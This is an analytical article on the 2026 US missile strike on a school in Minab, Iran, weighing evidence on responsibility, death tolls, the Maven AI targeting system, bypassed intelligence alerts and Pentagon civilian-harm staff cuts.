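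A contract limit can keep a model out of a whole class of weapons, but it does little to prevent mistaken strikes when a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would still have let Claude flag possible targets for commanders, as it reportedly did in Iran. If Claude helped put a clinic on a target list, the contract would not give Anthropic a chance to check the building before the strike.

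## What do the wars of 2025 and 2026 show?

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the best-documented American targeting mistake since the cuts. It happened on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Officials have described in some detail how the school got onto a target list.

### What the missiles hit

Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school had two storeys and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The school and the base had once been a single compound. A wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground at the school, according to the Bloomberg investigation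 *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds late in the morning. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents had not yet arrived. The missiles were part of a larger attack. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters analysis in The Business Standard, found signs of at least seven explosions along a stretch of about 325 metres.

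The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking next to the school. Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Israeli forces were striking launch sites in western Iran while American forces struck targets in the south, where the school was. President Trump first blamed Iran and then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence of this.

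Iranian state media reported 40 deaths within hours of the strike and later 168. Some later articles, also citing state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died. In April the county prosecutor lowered the total to 156 after DNA tests on many of the remains. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which looks for independent sources for each name, had counted at least 157 dead by October, 123 of them children.

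The US government has not confirmed any death toll. In March an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, told Fox News that only sources linked to the regime had confirmed the deaths, and asked what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars has since found independent sources for nearly all the names on the prosecutor's list, so the most reliable death toll is about 156 or 157.

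### What the investigations have found

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

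Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to a US strike in testimony to the House of Representatives.

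The Pentagon has not published the results of the investigation. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on. The findings were still secret on November 27, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). That week, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in relatives' civil case seeking compensation from the US government.

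The House's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could still delay handing it over by not declaring it complete.

The investigation may also have left out an important part of the problem. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. According to the version carried by KEYT, the Defense Intelligence Agency had been asked to take part only in an earlier, more superficial review. A command investigation can establish who approved the target, but an intelligence review could also show why the record stayed wrong for so long and whether other records have the same fault.

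A United Nations fact-finding mission has published the only official findings so far. In September it found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission wrote that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment and has kept its own findings secret.

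### Did AI choose the school?

People began asking about AI within two weeks. On March 11 a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven. That was a reason to ask whether AI had played a part, but it wasn't evidence about the school.

The more specific claim comes from the Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Its sources, who included officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, said the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets. Maven included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. Maven took several minutes to do much of the list preparation that had taken staff hours in past conflicts.

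The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it is unclear why. The Straits Times repeated in October that over-reliance on AI had contributed, citing the same investigation, so its report is not a second source.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that staff trusted Maven too much. The sources were close to the inquiry, but they were anonymous and spoke to only one news organisation. The evidence that AI picked out the school is much weaker. The building was already mislabelled when it entered Maven, and nobody has publicly reported that image-recognition software caused the error. It is also unclear whether "recommended" means that an algorithm ranked the site highly or that staff chose it with Maven's help. In either case, the software could have moved an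 old mistake through the process faster than people could question it.

Palantir's spokesperson said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The first claim fits the officials' account of the old record. But after the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. If Maven could not do this before February, the staff who expected it to were relying on a check it did not perform.

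The broader claim that Maven supported nearly all US strikes in Iran is plausible but unverified. Maven is used between the first intelligence inputs and later review, so most planned targets probably passed through it. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a percentage. "Supported" could also mean anything from ranking a target to showing it on a map.

### Did commanders bypass warnings?

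This claim began with a CNN report of July 7, 2026, based on three anonymous sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and several similar articles repeat that report, so they are not independent evidence for it.

The sources told CNN that the Pentagon's system for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders approved strikes despite the alerts, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the two databases involved as MIDB, an old system, and MARS, the AI-based system meant to replace it.

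Aydogan (2026) reported in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That order made sense if the main worry was losing track of a missile launcher, but it left many fixed sites unverified, even though a building's use can change.

The alerts concerned the age of the records, not whether a particular building was a school, and none of these accounts claims that commanders knew it was one. Sources told both Bloomberg and CNN that one analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A July letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) also mentions the analyst, but it relies on public reporting.

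The accounts of the alerts and of Maven are not fully consistent. If the databases already marked old records, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps the alerts did not carry over into Maven, so people who looked only at Maven never saw them. Or perhaps senior commanders knew about the alerts and the staff below them did not. Connecting the systems properly could solve the first problem, but the second would require commanders willing to delay a strike.

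### Which checks could have caught the mistake?

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by relying on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. The evidence about what happened to these checks at Minab is stronger for some than for others.

| Check | Status at the time of the strike | What is known about Minab |
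|---|---|---|
| Current target data | In place | The record was years old, and commanders reportedly bypassed alerts to verify such records |
| No-strike list | In place | Unknown whether the school was on it |
| Civilian environment analysis | Mostly cut | No member of the civilian harm team reviewed the site |
| Red team | Army training cut; status at Central Command unknown | Unknown whether one examined the target |
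| Legal review | In place | Unknown whether a lawyer reviewed this target, or what the lawyer saw |

The no-strike list would have helped only if someone had added the school. Public maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica. But American intelligence maps reportedly did not, so the school may well have been missing from the list too.

A lawyer would have faced a similar problem. If the target folder described a Revolutionary Guard facility without dating the information, the target would have looked lawful. A lawyer who asked how old the record was might have exposed the mistake, but lawyers had little time for each target during such a large opening attack. A red team could have asked what evidence showed that the Guards still used this particular building.

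Civilian environment analysis had the best chance of finding the school, because the school had been online for years. The Los Angeles Times notes that a review might still have missed it.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a basic check took 20 minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites would require about 333 hours of work. Central Command's civilian harm team had ten people before the cuts, and a team that size could finish in a little over four eight-hour days. Only one person remained until the command refilled a few posts, and one person would need about 42 eight-hour days.

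Nobody on the team reviewed the site, partly because the team had too few staff, but officials told Bloomberg that there was also a decision not to involve it in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

There is also a strong argument against putting most of the blame on the cuts, because the wrong record was older than the civilian harm programme. The wall was up by 2016 and the analyst noticed changes in 2019. The programme began in 2022 and was still working in early 2025, but nobody corrected the database in that time. However, the programme had little reason to check one building in Minab before a war with Iran looked likely. Former staff say the detailed mapping would have started months before the attack, and by then most of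 them had gone.

The cuts therefore removed one of the better chances to catch the mistake, but they did not cause it. Old data, the rush to finish the target list and misplaced trust in Maven may also have contributed.

### What was counted in Yemen and Iran?

Figures from these wars are easy to misread because they use different units. A target is a place, object or person that forces intend to attack. A strike is an attack, and a target may need several. A munition is a single bomb, missile or shell, and one strike may use many. By March 11, US forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran, while Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The US had therefore hit about 60 percent more targets, although comparing its 5,500 targets with Israel's 6,000 strikes would make the two campaigns look about the same size.

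In May Cooper told Congress that he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" that US forces had used in Iran. The number of active investigations does not show how many munitions harmed civilians, because two missiles hit the Minab school alone and the number leaves out cases that the military has closed or never opened.

Cooper also said that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly harmed, according to The Intercept. Some of these reports will turn out to be wrong or to involve strikes by other forces. Even so, one active investigation is very few for hundreds of reported incidents, unless Central Command had already closed many others. Months later, Central Command told The Intercept that it had nothing new to report.

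The cuts are easier to connect to the military's difficulty in checking reports of civilian harm than to any particular death. The Pentagon had removed most of the people who checked those reports and cancelled the database meant to support their work. Without investigations, the military may also miss mistakes and repeat them.

Total deaths in Iran are a poor measure of American mistakes. The World Health Organization counted 3,375 deaths before the ceasefire collapsed in July 2026. The Intercept, which quotes the figure, doesn't separate civilians from fighters or American strikes from Israeli ones.

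Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen during 52 days of American air and naval strikes in spring 2025, roughly as many as in the previous 23 years of US attacks there. ProPublica reported that one strike, in April, hit a migrant detention centre and killed at least 61 people. If Airwars counted all of them, that strike caused more than a quarter of the deaths in its tally.

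The timing also makes Yemen a poor test of the cuts, because the campaign took place while the civilian harm programme was still shrinking. Some of the specialists were still employed during the strikes, and whether commanders used them may have mattered more than how many there were.

### Why don't higher tolls prove that the cuts were responsible?

Other things changed at the same time, including the number of strikes. ProPublica reported that even before the Iran war, the US had carried out more strikes worldwide since Trump's return than in all four years of the Biden administration. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong building, 1,000 strikes will produce ten mistakes and 5,000 will produce 50, even if the checks are equally good.

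Total deaths can rise sharply without the average strike becoming deadlier, as happened in Somalia. Monitors recorded 21 US strikes there in 2024, with 189 deaths. In the first year of Trump's second term they recorded at least 125 strikes and as many as 359 deaths. Strikes rose about sixfold while deaths roughly doubled, so deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. These figures include fighters and do not show whether the strikes became more accurate.

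The rules of engagement also changed, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all of them anonymous. They told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of target. When lower-ranking commanders can approve an attack, fewer people may see the plan first. Broader categories allow attacks on people or places that were previously off limits. Looser rules can also let commanders accept more civilian deaths around a correctly identified target. Even a fully staffed civilian harm programme could not have reversed these decisions, because its advisers had no veto.

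Civilian deaths also depend on where the targets are. Striking a missile launcher in an empty desert endangers fewer bystanders than striking a naval base beside a school, so a war that moves from the desert into towns will probably kill more civilians even if nothing else changes.

These causes are hard to separate because Hegseth favoured both fewer restrictions on commanders and smaller civilian harm teams, and the two changes came within about a year of each other. A simple comparison of deaths before and after February 2025 would combine the effects of both policies with that of the larger number of strikes, so it couldn't show how much each contributed.

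Misidentification was also a serious problem before the programme existed. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. This happened before the civilian harm staff were cut, and when the military was not trying to hit 1,000 targets in a day. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban target.

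The Kabul strike shows that a terrible mistake can happen even with lawyers, commanders and the older targeting rules in place. Defenders of the cuts can reasonably conclude that Minab might have happened even without them. But the Kabul strike was also a main reason for creating the programme, and it supports the view that the older checks were not enough, though it cannot show how much better the new ones were. The US carried out relatively few strikes during most of the programme's short existence, so there is little experience to compare with the Iran war.

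### What data would separate the causes?

The Pentagon would first have to publish the number of strikes alongside the civilian deaths. Suppose 20 of a command's 1,000 strikes killed civilians before the cuts, and 90 of its 3,000 strikes did afterwards. At the old rate of 2 percent, 3,000 strikes would have produced 60 such cases. The extra strikes therefore explain 40 of the 70 additional cases. The other 30 come from the rise in the rate to 3 percent, which weaker checks, looser rules and more crowded targets could all help to explain.

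Investigators would then have to separate cases in which forces misidentified the target, such as hitting a school they believed was a barracks, from cases in which they hit a real barracks and knowingly accepted that people next door would die. A rise in misidentification would point towards poor data or missing checks, including those the cuts removed. A rise in knowingly accepted deaths would point more towards looser rules of engagement or targets in more densely populated areas. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a strike on a real barracks by staff who did not know that anyone lived next door.

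To go further, investigators would need a record of each strike with at least:

- the type of target, how many people lived nearby and which munitions forces used
- the age of the intelligence, and whether anyone bypassed an alert about it
- whether software proposed or ranked the target
- who approved the strike, and under which rules
- whether a lawyer, a red team or a civilian harm specialist examined it, and for how long

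They could then compare similar strikes. If planned attacks on buildings in towns went wrong more often without a specialist's review, under the same rules and with equally old data, that would be good evidence that losing the specialists mattered. The comparison would have to adjust for difficulty, because commands may send their hardest cases to specialists, which would make the specialists' results look worse than they should.

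A smaller test could use the 1,000 or more targets from the first day of the Iran war. An independent team could take a random sample, check what each building was in February 2026 and compare that with the target record. This would show how many other records were wrong and how many had alerts that commanders bypassed. The team could then give the original records to experienced civilian harm specialists, without telling them which were wrong, and count how many errors they caught.
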